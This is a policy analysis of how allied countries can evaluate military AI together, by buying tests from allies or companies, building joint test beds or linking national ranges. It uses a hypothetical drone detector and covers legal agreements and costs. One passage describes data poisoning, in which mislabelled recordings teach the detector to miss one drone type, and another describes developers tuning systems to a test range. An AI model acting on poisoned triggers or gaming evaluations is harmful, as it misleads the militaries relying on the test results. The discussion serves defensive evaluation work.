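# Buying tests or building shared test beds: how allied countries can evaluate military AI together

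## Why allies need to test military AI together, and the ways to do it

Test and evaluation (T&E) means running a system under set conditions, measuring what it does, and judging whether it is fit for its purpose. Armed forces do this before they accept a radar, a missile or software, and they increasingly have to do it for systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that AI is machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Few countries have all the data, computers, test sites and specialists needed to test it. Allied governments can fill the gaps by buying tests from one another or from companies, building a test facility together, or linking the facilities they already have.

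The US Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes two kinds of military testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its written requirements. Operational testing has typical military users operate the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it is effective and suitable for combat. For example, a radar can meet its full specification and still be of little help to a tired crew in heavy rain.

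In a hypothetical country of six million people, the defence ministry runs an AI system that monitors radar and camera feeds around airfields, ports and power stations and raises an alarm when it detects a drone. Drone designs change fast, so the ministry retrains the system every three months on new recordings. Somebody has to check each new version before it goes live, but the ministry has no AI test facility of its own.

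### Why AI strains ordinary testing

Testers of conventional equipment rely on sampling. They fly an aircraft at a number of heights and speeds and assume that its behaviour changes smoothly in between. Where it does not, as near the speed of sound, they can predict the change from physics. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the main American guidance on AI, explains why this approach fails for machine learning. In most cases no theory predicts where a system's behaviour will change abruptly. A very small change in the input can produce a very different output, and failures may be scattered across the whole range of normal conditions instead of concentrated at its edges.

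The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It expects testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because a standard statistical test plan may describe the average well but miss failures between its test points. Testers have to search for those failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next.

A test result therefore holds for the conditions of the test and little else. US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, regularly takes part in trials of counter-drone equipment, and its next one will be the first in an urban area, as Vincent reported in *Northcom's next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area* (2026). An earlier exercise took place at Yuma, in the Arizona desert. Buildings hide drones from radar and produce their own echoes, so a detection rate measured in the desert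 is a poor guide to the rate in a city street.

A drone detector's test results also depend on the mix of objects in the sky. Its recall is the share of real drones that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system in the country of six million finds 90 per cent of drones and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of everything else. At a trial with 500 drones and 500 other objects, it gives 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 99 per cent. Around a real airfield, there might be 10 drones among 10,000 objects in a week. The same software then gives 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and its precision drops to 8 per cent. The Department of Defense makes a related point about a hypothetical chemical-agent detector, which may raise too many false alarms for troops to use if developers reward it mainly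 for catching attacks.

The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) notes that performance could change significantly with every update to a fielded model. Retraining calls for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that the new version can still do everything the old one could. The country of six million needs four such rounds a year. If it wants to cover five types of drone, four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, day and night, and jamming on or off, it faces 240 combinations in each round. Testing each combination just once per round would take 960 trials a year and still reveal little about error rates.

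Even if no one changes a model, its performance falls as the world moves away from the training data, a problem testers call drift. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, says there is no established consensus on how often to re-examine a model in service. The Department of Defense writes that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". Budgets therefore have to cover test teams, tools and sites for as long as the system is in use, whereas a conventional programme might run them down after delivery.

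An enemy can also work on the model itself. It can shape the inputs so that the model misreads them, for instance by altering a drone's outline or its radar echo. It can tamper with the training data, which specialists call data poisoning. Someone who slipped mislabelled recordings into a quarterly update could teach the detector to treat one model of drone as a bird, and ordinary tests might well miss it, since the detector would go on performing normally with every other drone. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts spent nearly two years agreeing on good practice in this field. Their conclusions, in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), include specific tests of attacks on data and models, alongside exercises by independent "red teams" that play the enemy. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

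### What an AI test bed contains

A test bed is the data, simulators, computers, instrumented sites and staff that testers use to examine a class of systems. Any part that exists as a file is easy to copy, but some files are more useful than others to the ally that receives them.

A drone detector needs to be tested on correctly labelled recordings of drones, birds, helicopters, rain and empty sky that resemble what it will encounter in service. Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, and the Department of Defense provides for separate, independent sets that only outside testers use. An ally could copy such a set in an afternoon, but every extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and the set is no longer a valid test once developers have trained on it. Recordings from military radars also reveal what the radars can detect.

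Simulators can run thousands of cases that nobody could test in real flights, and they too can be copied like any other software. Showing that they match reality is much harder, because the simulated world may lack a feature on which the model depends. The Department of Defense expects that building and checking such simulations could be lengthy, complex and expensive, and the checking requires live trials for comparison. An ally with a different coastline or climate would have to repeat some of the checking. Computing power is easier to obtain because governments can buy or rent it, although secret data may rule out an ordinary commercial cloud.

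Instrumented ranges are scarce. They are areas of land, sea and airspace with sensors that record where every object is, so that testers can check the system's reports against those records. A drone range also needs permission to fly and to jam radio signals, which is hard to get near towns and airports. Even American companies have struggled for access. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reported that most commercial firms could not reach test space with the conditions they might face in the field, a gap that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wanted to close. In August 2026 the US Army opened its ranges to private industry to speed up work on drones, counter-drone systems and other weapons (Sampson, 2026, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*). By October the Air Force was working with the Army to open its own ranges to approved firms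 (Seck, 2026, *US Air Force, Army eye industry access on test ranges*).

Skilled staff are about as hard to duplicate as land. A test bed needs engineers who can design and interpret trials, and a red team that knows how machine-learning models fail. The red team can give its attack software to an ally, but a script that defeated last year's model may not work on this year's, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

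### Why one ally's results matter to another

Allied forces operate side by side, and their systems exchange data. If the detector in the country of six million passes a false track to a neighbour's air-defence battery, the battery may fire at it. The battery's commander has good reason to ask for the detector's error rate, and to ask again after each retraining.

Many governments also buy military AI abroad. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, describes how European allies assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the United States would follow the principles of responsible use that both sides had begun to agree on. The second Trump administration has since put speed ahead of many of the concerns behind those principles. Buyers that could once point to a shared policy now need test results more, but they may have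 no right to them. The Department of Defense cautions its own officials that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover the data a contractor used to train and test a model, and that wording on "software" may not cover the model itself. Foreign buyers are unlikely to be in a stronger position than the department.

States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions have a legal duty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The experts whose work CNAS summarised want governments to design test requirements with these reviews in mind. An ally's test report can supply part of the evidence, but each government still makes its own legal decision.

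A country that receives an ally's test results needs to know not only whether the system passed, but which version the ally tested, under what conditions and with what data. The US Department of Defense recommends "data cards", short records of a dataset's origin, when and why it was collected, how it was processed and its known limits. Allies could attach these cards to the results they exchange. Agreeing on what to measure will take longer. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for systems with open-ended uses, so allies cannot simply adopt American ones.

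### Three ways to share the work

In testing-as-a-service, one party pays another for each test it runs at a facility it neither owns nor helped to fund. The seller may be an ally's defence ministry or a company; a 2021 proposal for international testing-as-a-service applied the idea to alliances. A joint test bed is one that several countries fund and govern together. In a network of national facilities, the test sites remain nationally or privately owned, and users get access through a common programme, budget or set of rules. NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), which works with test centres in member countries, comes close to this model. On 29 October 2026, DIANA signed a memorandum with Ukraine that makes it possible for them to develop and test technologies together (NATO, 2026).

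These arrangements differ in who pays for the building, who decides what to test, and who sees the results. Official names are a poor guide to these differences, since any of the arrangements can be called a "centre" or "hub".

| Arrangement | Who pays for the building | Who decides what to test | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing-as-a-service | The ally or company that owns it | The customer, within the owner's timetable and safety rules | The customer, and the owner as far as the contract allows |
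| Joint test bed | All the partners, under an agreed cost-sharing rule | The partners together, usually through a board | The partners, on the terms of their agreement |
| Network of national facilities | Each owner pays for its own site; a common budget may cover links and test time | The common programme for the tests it funds, and the owner for the rest | Whoever the common rules name |

The answers about results are the least settled. Staff who run a trial for a customer will learn something about the customer's system regardless of the contract, and partners in a joint test bed may agree to keep some national tests private. Customers and partners differ more sharply in their control over the facility. As a customer, the country of six million could order a test of its detector every three months, but it could not make the owner install a new type of jammer. As a partner, it could argue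 for the jammer and vote on it, but it would also have to help pay for equipment that other partners wanted.

The terms "joint test bed" and "testing-as-a-service" describe a user's relationship with a facility, so one facility can be both. Suppose five countries build a drone range together and sell spare weeks to outsiders. The five owners paid for the range and vote on its programme, so for them it is a joint test bed. A sixth country that books a week is buying testing-as-a-service, because it pays a fee, has no vote and keeps its own results.

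The sixth country's fee will probably include something towards the range's upkeep, but the country becomes a partner only if the money also brings a share of ownership or a vote on what the range tests. The owners might instead offer a discount in return for seeing the results, which would give them information about the sixth country's defences, but that country would still be a customer.

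## The case for buying tests from allies and companies

Zoe Stanley-Lockman (2021) proposed in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* that allies sell one another AI tests. She wrote the paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, to find out how much American officials could achieve with existing defence agreements.

The case for buying tests from allies starts with existing legal agreements. In 2021 the United States had test agreements with Australia, Canada and nine European countries, as well as a joint one with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. These agreements let the parties use each other's test facilities, so close allies need no new treaty. Under the agreements, the visitor reimburses the host for each use, so a country that needs one test a year pays for only one.

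Countries that buy tests from allies or companies do not have to pay into a common fund. Stanley-Lockman expects funding to be a problem for joint test beds, because governments have to coordinate politically and commit budgets before anyone can build them. She concludes that testing-as-a-service could be "an easier, or at least faster, alternative to joint test beds".

She thinks purchased tests could fill the gap until joint test beds are running, or could be a lasting alternative for countries that cannot afford their own test facilities. A stopgap has to be available soon and good enough for a few years. If a country relies on purchased tests permanently, the seller must keep the facility open, up to date and available to outsiders for as long as the customer's system is in service.

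Stanley-Lockman accepts that a joint test bed may be the best choice technically, since its designers can include modern methods and software from the start, but she expects buying tests to bring other benefits. A system that behaves predictably at an unfamiliar foreign site gives allies evidence that it works outside its home country's test conditions. Early purchases would also show how willing allies are to exchange test data. Because the agreements let the Pentagon post staff to foreign facilities, she also suggests working groups of testers from several countries, which could agree on how to document data and models and how to test them against deliberate attack.

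She concedes several limits. In 2021 Australia and New Zealand were the only Indo-Pacific countries with access to these arrangements, and Japan, South Korea and India would have needed new ones. Qualified people for the working groups may be hard to find. If collaborative testing became more expensive, European Union members might prefer to invest in European facilities and depend less on the United States. Allies may also hesitate to share test data that reveals weaknesses in their systems. She answers that the countries already in the scheme have handled such concerns before, have a legal way to exchange data, and could decide in advance which kinds of test data they are most willing to share.

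A larger difficulty is that a right of access is of little use without a suitable place to test. German soldiers can try out equipment at an American test centre in Panama because the centre has a jungle. But an agreement cannot supply labelled recordings of drones, a validated simulator or a team that knows how to attack a machine-learning model if the host has none to spare. Stanley-Lockman herself describes a growing consensus that the Pentagon's test infrastructure, methods and workforce all had to change to cope with AI. Buying tests is faster than building a test bed only if someone already owns the right facility and has free time on it.

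### How one ally buys a test from another

In December 2001, Congress authorised the Secretary of Defense, with the concurrence of the Secretary of State, to make agreements with foreign countries and international organisations that let each side test defence equipment at the other's facilities (10 U.S.C. § 2350l). The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has administered the resulting International Test and Evaluation Program since 2003. The Pentagon recently halved the size of the DOT&E office, as Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has pointed out.

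Before the programme existed, allies generally got American test services through foreign military sales, according to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*, a chapter of the office's annual report for fiscal 2024. In that system, the US government sells weapons, equipment and services to other governments. Under reciprocal use, the United States can also be the customer. American forces have tested missiles and ocean sensors in Norway this way, for example.

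A purchase begins with an umbrella memorandum, a standing agreement between defence ministries that sets the general terms for later test projects but does not order any particular test. Canada's, from September 2002, is the earliest. These agreements last for decades. The Dutch one took effect in 2004 and, after an extension, runs until 2034.

The two sides need a project arrangement for that. According to DOT&E's report for fiscal 2018, the arrangement identifies the systems under test, the location, the test organisations and their responsibilities, the points of contact and the estimated dates. It also contains the financial, legal and security terms.

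Negotiating all this for every trial would be slow, so DOT&E introduced "omnibus" arrangements for tests that recur. The partners agree on the security, legal and financial terms once, then add a short annex for each new test. In 2006 Canada signed a 20-year omnibus arrangement to test the air-to-ground weapons of its CF-18 fighters. Other arrangements also use annexes. In fiscal 2024 Germany added three to an arrangement on defence against chemical, biological and similar threats, and completed the testing under all three within the year.

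The country of six million could use the same method for its drone detector. If it had an umbrella memorandum with the United States, it could negotiate one project arrangement naming the detector, the test range and the rules for protecting its recordings. Each quarter it would add an annex listing the new software version, the dates and the drones to be flown. Stanley-Lockman points out that the standard template allows several test periods over several years, which suits systems that need testing throughout their lives.

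The statute also sets the price. Any agreement under it has to follow these rules, which apply whichever country is the host:

| | Direct cost | Indirect cost |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A cost that the facility can easily and readily trace to one particular piece of its work or output, and that it would have avoided if the visitor had not used it | A cost that the facility cannot easily and readily trace to one particular piece of its work or output |
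| What it may include | Labour, materials, facilities, utilities, equipment, supplies and other resources that the visitor's use, or maintenance for that use, consumes or damages | General and administrative expenses that the owner divides among several users, for such things as base operations, supervision, office supplies and utilities |
| What the visitor pays | The full amount that the host incurs in providing test services through its own officers, employees or government agencies | Only as much as the memorandum or other agreement specifies, which may be nothing |

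Suppose, with invented figures, that a week of trials for the drone detector costs $200,000 in overtime, fuel and target drones, and the range attributes $50,000 of its security and administration costs to that week. The host must charge the $200,000, but it may add some or all of the $50,000 only if the agreement provides for it.

Some costs are harder to classify as direct or indirect. For example, a technician on the permanent payroll may spend a whole week on the visitor's trial. That week's salary does not look like an indirect cost, because the range can easily trace it to the trial. The statute lists labour among the direct costs, but the salary does not quite meet the definition of a direct cost, because the range would have paid the technician anyway. The financial terms of the project arrangement need to settle such cases.

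Similarly, labelling test data, such as radar recordings, is a direct cost of a customer's test if the host does it because the customer's detector needs a new set, but not if the host did it years earlier for its own use.

When the United States is the host, the Secretary of Defense decides whether the indirect charge is appropriate. The secretary may delegate that decision only to the deputy secretary and one other official. By law, the payments go back to the budget accounts that paid for the test. A range therefore does not lose money on a foreign visitor, but it cannot make a profit to spend on new equipment.

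Allies can also choose cooperative test and evaluation, in which they plan a test together and share its costs and results. Australia and the United Kingdom, for example, have joined the United States in a cooperative project to test the F-35 fighter at Edwards Air Force Base and China Lake, both in California. The partners share the planning, trials, analysis, reporting and costs. The Netherlands, by contrast, pays to test its F-35s at Edwards under a reciprocal-use arrangement that runs until 2034. A cooperative project would suit the country of six million if a neighbour used the same drone detector and wanted to answer the same questions.

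Bilateral agreements restrict who may see test results. In 2017 the United States and the United Kingdom tested missile defences at the Hebrides range in Scotland during a nine-nation exercise. Their bilateral agreement allowed them to share results only with each other, although the other participants also had ships and aircraft there. The United Kingdom then had to sign separate arrangements with the rest. The 2015 agreement among the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom avoids this problem because any group of the five can test together and share what they learn.

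### What allies have bought

Allies have used the programme steadily. DOT&E counted more than 185 test projects between 2002 and fiscal 2018, or about a dozen a year. Its report for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, lists 34 agreements in effect at some point in the year. Based on DOT&E's description of each agreement, 24 are for reciprocal use, three for cooperative tests, three for equipment transfers and four for working groups.

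Many customers came for test conditions they lack at home. Germany tested rifles in desert, cold and tropical climates. Australian, British and German specialists in chemical and biological defence went to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where the US Army stages realistic attacks. The US Navy's research laboratory flew a Learjet fitted with missile simulators against the defences of Canadian warships off Hawaii. Eight of the 34 agreements concern defence against chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and five concern electronic warfare.

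Three concern robotic or autonomous vehicles, and none involves buying a test. Under one, the US Army's test command transfers measuring equipment and software to the German armed forces so that Germany can standardise how it tests autonomous vehicles. The second, set up in 2018, is a working group with Germany to align instruments and requirements. Under the third, from 2020, American and Italian testers exchange procedures for unmanned vehicles, including armed ones.

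No entry on the list is clearly for evaluating an AI model, but the descriptions are short, and some of the larger systems listed, such as the F-35, may contain machine learning that a broader test would exercise. The mechanism can be used for software. Canada has used it since 2020 to test and validate a program that displays data from sensors, weapons and simulations, and in 2018 it had an arrangement to validate a virtual simulation system.

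By the end of fiscal 2025, the legal mechanism had existed for almost 24 years and Stanley-Lockman's paper for four, but the list includes no clear sale of an AI evaluation between allies. This counts against the most optimistic reading of her proposal. The list does not give reasons. Perhaps no owner had a suitable facility to offer, or customers would not send their data abroad or preferred to hire companies at home. The working groups do fit her idea that testers should first agree on methods, but the German group had been meeting for seven years by 2025, and its work had not yet led to a joint test or a purchase on the list.

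Her objection about the Indo-Pacific is weaker now that a memorandum between Japan and the United States has taken effect, in March 2024. It runs until March 2049 and gives Japan a legal basis for ordering tests, though the fiscal 2025 list contains no Japanese project. The United States then had 12 bilateral memorandums, which matches the 11 partners of 2021 plus Japan. South Korea and India still had none, although DOT&E reported talks with further countries that it did not name.

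Stanley-Lockman also cites a precedent, the Pentagon's programme for testing foreign products it may want to buy. According to Colonel Jeffrey Naff's *Foreign Comparative Testing (FCT) Program Overview* (2025), the Pentagon contracts directly with the foreign company, without a competition, and needs neither an international agreement nor a project arrangement. An average project costs $500,000 to $700,000 a year and takes 18 to 24 months. By May 2025 the programme had run 1,338 projects, and 365 had led to purchases worth more than $12 billion in total. It had 80 projects under way and classed 14 of them under autonomy.

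The United States tests foreign autonomous systems when one of its military services is interested in buying them. This is a weak precedent for selling tests to allies, because the Pentagon chooses the product and funds the work. A company in the country of six million could offer its drone detector and might get American evidence that it works, but the country's defence ministry could not order a retest every quarter.

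### Buying from companies

A ministry can hire a company without any memorandum between governments. In February 2021, the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) asked firms to offer AI testing services to the Defense Department and the rest of the US government, as Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported. The JAIC expected to sign 15 to 25 blanket purchase agreements, which fix the general terms in advance, with the company earning money only when an agency places an order (Edwards, 2021). A year later, the JAIC announced agreements with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses.

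The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the JAIC's work in 2022, set out the terms in its *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022). Agencies could spend up to $249,548,124 in total and $15 million on any one order between 27 January 2022 and 26 January 2027. They could buy testing tools, have new ones developed, or pay a vendor to test a model with them. In an undated leaflet, *Test and Evaluation Services*, CDAO promised that ordering would take less than 90 days. Any US federal agency could use the agreements, but the guide did not provide for orders from allied governments.

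The agreements seem to have been little used. HigherGov, a commercial site that tracks federal contracts, shows no money obligated under them on its page *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*. Its record for one vendor, the data company Scale AI, also shows zero (*W52P1J22A0073*). Such sites can miss orders, so the zeros do not prove that nobody bought a test. The agreements remained open, but the CDAO decided not to admit new vendors in fiscal 2025, according to *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*, a page on Tradewinds, the office's contracting site.

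The ceiling was a poor guide to how much work each vendor could expect. Even if agencies had spent all of it, the 79 vendors would have received an average of about $3.2 million each over five years, and none of that was guaranteed. A company can write test software on that basis, but it is unlikely to build an instrumented range.

The Pentagon has bought AI testing through separate contracts. In February 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI for a year to create a framework for testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported. The work included test sets for military support tasks, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. Scale AI later signed an umbrella contract worth up to $100 million for data preparation and model testing, according to MSPoweruser's *Scale AI wins $100M DoD ceiling contract*. The US Army chose Striveworks to develop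 ways to test the processes that keep AI models running, as Intelligence Community News' *U.S. Army awards Striveworks SBIR Phase II* reported. A one-year order for AI testing in Laurel, Maryland, runs from early 2026 to early 2027, according to the contract tracker Govly.

A company that both prepares data and tests models may end up checking its own work. If it labelled the recordings used to train a drone detector, and then labels the test recordings by the same rules, any mistake in the rules will appear in both sets and the test will not reveal it. A ministry that buys from such a company should ask for test data from another source.

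In March 2026, five years after the JAIC's first request, American agencies were still looking for a common way to test AI. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited companies to supply an "evaluation harness" under a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that feeds test cases to a model, records the answers and scores them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) reported that the government wanted to use one harness for many programmes and any vendor's AI. The harness would have to run automated attacks on the model, simulate poor network connections, and let experts compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. The government also wanted benchmarks that developers could not easily game.

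The harness also had to work on "air-gapped" networks, which have no connection to the outside. An ally that bought a similar product could run the tests on its own secure computers without sending its model or recordings abroad, which would ease the reluctance that Stanley-Lockman describes. The ally would still need its own labelled data and people who could interpret the scores, and no harness can replace a live trial with real drones and jamming. Unless the company also ran the tests, the ally would be buying a tool rather than testing-as-a-service.

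For live trials, companies can sell time at ranges that they operate for a government. The defence company QinetiQ runs the British defence ministry's 16 land, sea and air ranges and test facilities, according to *£1.5 billion contract with QinetiQ for test and evaluation services*, from the ministry's procurement body, DE&S. The ministry and QinetiQ signed the original 25-year agreement in 2003 and in May 2025 extended it by five years, to 2033, for £1.54 billion. QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025) also announced a further order of £166 million for investments in test facilities. The extension should prepare the ranges for newer technology, including uncrewed systems, according to the UK Defence Journal.

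The extension works out at about £308 million a year. Unlike the Pentagon's purchase agreements, it pays for a standing service, with sites and specialists that remain in place between tests, so other customers can buy from an existing organisation. Barton reported in *QinetiQ launches ‘Droneworks' and plans complex UAS jamming testing* that QinetiQ has launched Droneworks, a service for drone developers that it provides through the same agreement. The company offers engineering help and specialist assessment, and was planning complex trials of drones under jamming. A maker of drone detectors would need much the same test conditions.

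When a country buys tests from an ally, a company may run the test site. The British government's *Major £1.5 billion defence contract with British firm ensures world-class equipment testing* notes that QinetiQ operates the Hebrides range, where the United States tests missile defences under a reciprocal-use arrangement with the British defence ministry. Forces from 12 countries took part in the trials there in May 2025, with 24 ships.

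## The case for building joint test beds

Countries that build a test bed together can design it around their own systems and decide jointly what it tests next, whereas a country that buys tests has to take the facility more or less as its owner built it. But the partners in a joint test bed have to settle questions of money, votes and data before anyone can run a test.

### Who has called for joint AI test beds

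In October 2020 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence, listed an international test bed among nine ideas for lasting cooperation with allies. It hoped that such projects would let allies pool resources, avoid duplicating work and share good practice. Stanley-Lockman wrote in 2021 that experts had suggested joint test beds, citing only the commission.

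The commission discussed the idea in a single sentence. It named two models: the National AI Research Institutes, which several American agencies fund together, and AI4EU, a European Union project that built an online platform for sharing AI resources. Neither tests military equipment. The commission was more specific about funding in a separate proposal for an international centre of excellence, which would coordinate research and be funded by all its members. It also thought the defence research programme of the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) might produce a test bed that other coalitions could use later.

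Much of the technical argument comes from a report written the same month by Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official; Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser; and their colleague Gabrielle Chefitz. They argued that better testing would increase trust in military AI and so speed up its deployment, according to *Building Trust Through Testing*, a page from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that published Stanley-Lockman's paper. Their main recommendations concerned American institutions. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* reported that they wanted the Pentagon to fund research with industry and universities, create a central body to coordinate AI testing, and match the amount of testing to the risk.

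In 2026, advocates of allied testing were mostly asking for shared access. *Innovation ranges*, an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urged NATO to open more test sites across the alliance, make them easier for small companies to use, and align standards. While promoting a series of test events, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO Allied Command Transformation, argued that NATO lets countries "de-risk" adaptation together by testing what is on the market with companies from many allies. Neither he nor the Atlantic Council asked governments to pay for a common facility.

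The fullest case for pooling money has to draw on several people's arguments. It rests on four premises: that existing ranges do not suit AI, that a new facility can combine simulation and live trials from the start, that common methods make results acceptable to every partner, and that the facility's owners have a say in what is tested.

### The argument and its weak points

At the CSET event, Flournoy said that the Pentagon's established test organisation was not well suited to AI. Ashley Llorens of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory added that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a range, because engineers first have to work out which failsafes to build in. In 2024 the Defense Science Board was still calling for a strategic shift in American testing, including continuous testing. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) urged rigorous methods for checking that AI and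 autonomous systems comply with technical best practice, American military policy and plans for future operations.

These are reasons to modernise, but a government can modernise a range it already owns. Much of what older ranges lack is data, software and specialists, which don't require a new site. The argument for a joint facility is stronger where no partner has enough suitable land or airspace. Even the United Kingdom, with its 16 ranges and test facilities, has this problem. According to the British government's *Future Advantage through Evaluation*, testing increasingly capable, connected and adaptive systems realistically within the country is neither practical nor affordable. A country of six million people is likely to have even fewer options. The British government sees an opportunity in working with allies that face the same risks.

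Stanley-Lockman argues on technical grounds that a new facility could be designed for virtual, live and blended testing. In a blended test, a real drone flies over the range while a simulator adds 30 more to the signal from the detector's radar, so staff can test the detector against a swarm without building or launching one. If it misses one of the simulated drones, the staff can fly a real one along the same path the next morning and correct the simulator if the real echo differs from the simulated one. An older range can do some of this, but its radars, recorders and computers may date from different decades and be hard to connect.

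The trend towards simulation also weakens the case for a common site. The National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021) found that virtual testing was increasingly the only practical approach for certain applications. If most tests move into software, allies can copy the software and need to share only the live trials that check it. Those trials will still matter. A supporter of Latvia's new drone range, quoted by the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT (2026), said that nobody can buy a system properly "only on paper or in a laboratory". A joint test bed therefore makes the most sense for systems that need many live trials under conditions that few partners can provide.

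A joint test bed would give allies common methods. If five countries test their drone detectors against the same flights and define a false alarm the same way, each can understand the others' results without first working out how they were produced. A permanent staff would also see how different systems fail. In discussing bilateral test agreements, Stanley-Lockman suggests that allies use data from past tests to identify the attacks that threaten several of them and the failures most likely in a given situation. Her suggestion may suit a joint test bed better, because the records would already be in one place.

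However, allies can agree on methods without sharing a test site. If every partner judges products on the same range, developers have a reason to tune their products to it. A detector could learn the local hills, birds and radio noise and pass every year, but do badly on another coast. Partners could reduce this risk by changing the tests often, keeping some of the data secret and repeating a sample of trials elsewhere, though relying more on other sites would reduce the benefit of a common one.

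The last premise is political. A vote on the test programme matters most to small countries, whose orders may be too small to influence a seller. But if one country needs a new jammer, the other partners can still outvote it under majority rule, and any one of them can block the request under unanimity. A customer that dislikes a facility can take its money elsewhere, which is harder for a country that helped pay for the building. Stanley-Lockman's objection about funding also still applies, because nobody votes until governments have committed the money.

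### How partners would set one up

Suppose the country of six million and four neighbours decide to build a test bed for drone detectors. Their defence ministries begin with a founding agreement that states what the test bed is for, who belongs to it and how long it will last. They may prefer a memorandum to a treaty, because a treaty would usually need the approval of parliaments. The purpose should be narrow enough to guide spending. "Military AI" would be too broad, since it could include both drone detection and translation, which need quite different data, staff and equipment.

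The agreement also sets the test bed's legal form. The host's defence ministry can run it on behalf of the others, which is simple but gives the host most of the control. The partners can instead set up a company that hires staff and signs contracts in its own name, or attach the project to an organisation such as NATO, which already has rules for multinational staff and secret documents.

Next the five countries choose a host. It has to supply land, airspace and permission to jam radio signals, and its law will usually govern accidents, employment and data protection. The others will want a promise that the host will not close the site to them in a crisis, when they most need to retest their detectors. The host's own forces may also compete for the land. LRT reported that Latvia expects the Sēlija training area, where it has its drone range, to eventually host about 1,500 conscripts and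 allied troops. The five countries could also divide the facility, with the range in one country and the computers and data in another.

The cost-sharing rule fixes what each partner pays, for example an equal share, a share based on the size of its economy, or a charge for the time it uses. It should treat construction and running costs separately and say who pays if the project goes over budget. (A later section works through the sums.)

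Voting rules determine whether a small partner has real influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the five countries pay 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of the costs, with the country of six million paying 8. If votes are proportional to contributions and a simple majority is enough, the two largest contributors can decide everything. If a decision also needs the support of three of the five countries, those two need at least one other partner, which gives the smallest some bargaining power. The partners might require unanimity for a few decisions, such as admitting a new member or releasing data to outsiders, and leave the daily timetable to the director.

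The partners need a separate rule for access. If they divide the range's 40 usable weeks a year according to contributions, the country of six million gets 3.2 weeks, but it needs at least four because it retrains its detector every quarter. A guaranteed minimum for every partner would solve this. Reserving a few weeks would also allow urgent tests when a new type of drone appears, without one partner having to ask another to give up its place.

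Data is probably the hardest subject for the agreement to settle. The agreement has to cover the recordings that partners bring, the results that the tests produce, and the common test set that no developer may see. Most defence contracts leave data rights with the contractor, as Stanley-Lockman notes, so a ministry may have to obtain those rights before it promises its recordings to others. She also describes annexes to existing American defence agreements that list the technical data the two sides may exchange. The partners in a test bed could use similar lists and add to them as trust grows.

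Technical methods can reduce how much the partners have to reveal. Homomorphic encryption lets partners compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Federated learning trains a model at several sites, so no partner has to hand over its data. Stanley-Lockman cites an estimate that federated learning needs ten times as much computing as training on data in one place, and she recommends it only for narrow priorities. For testing, a secure room is often simpler. Each partner brings its model to the common data, receives its scores and takes no recordings home.

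Finally, the partners agree on how a country can leave. A departing country might have to give two years' notice and pay its share of any contracts already signed. It can take back its recordings, but other countries' engineers will keep what they have learned from them. Removing the recordings from the common test set would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. The partners may therefore want to require data to stay in the common set for a fixed period, even if its owner leaves.

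### Joint facilities outside AI

Allies have shared naval test ranges for about half a century. NATO's Naval Forces Sensor and Weapon Accuracy Check Sites, or FORACS, measure errors in the target directions given by a warship's sensors, such as radar and sonar. An error of half a degree misplaces a target 20 kilometres away by about 175 metres. During a test, a ship sails a set course while instruments fix the true positions of the ship and a target. Engineers compare these positions with the ship's sensor readings, calculate each sensor's error, and tell the crew what to correct.

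Allies set up FORACS in the 1970s. The partners, which include the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Denmark, Norway and Greece, fund it jointly and oversee it through a steering committee. Ships can use sites in Norway, on Crete and at a US Navy range in the Bahamas.

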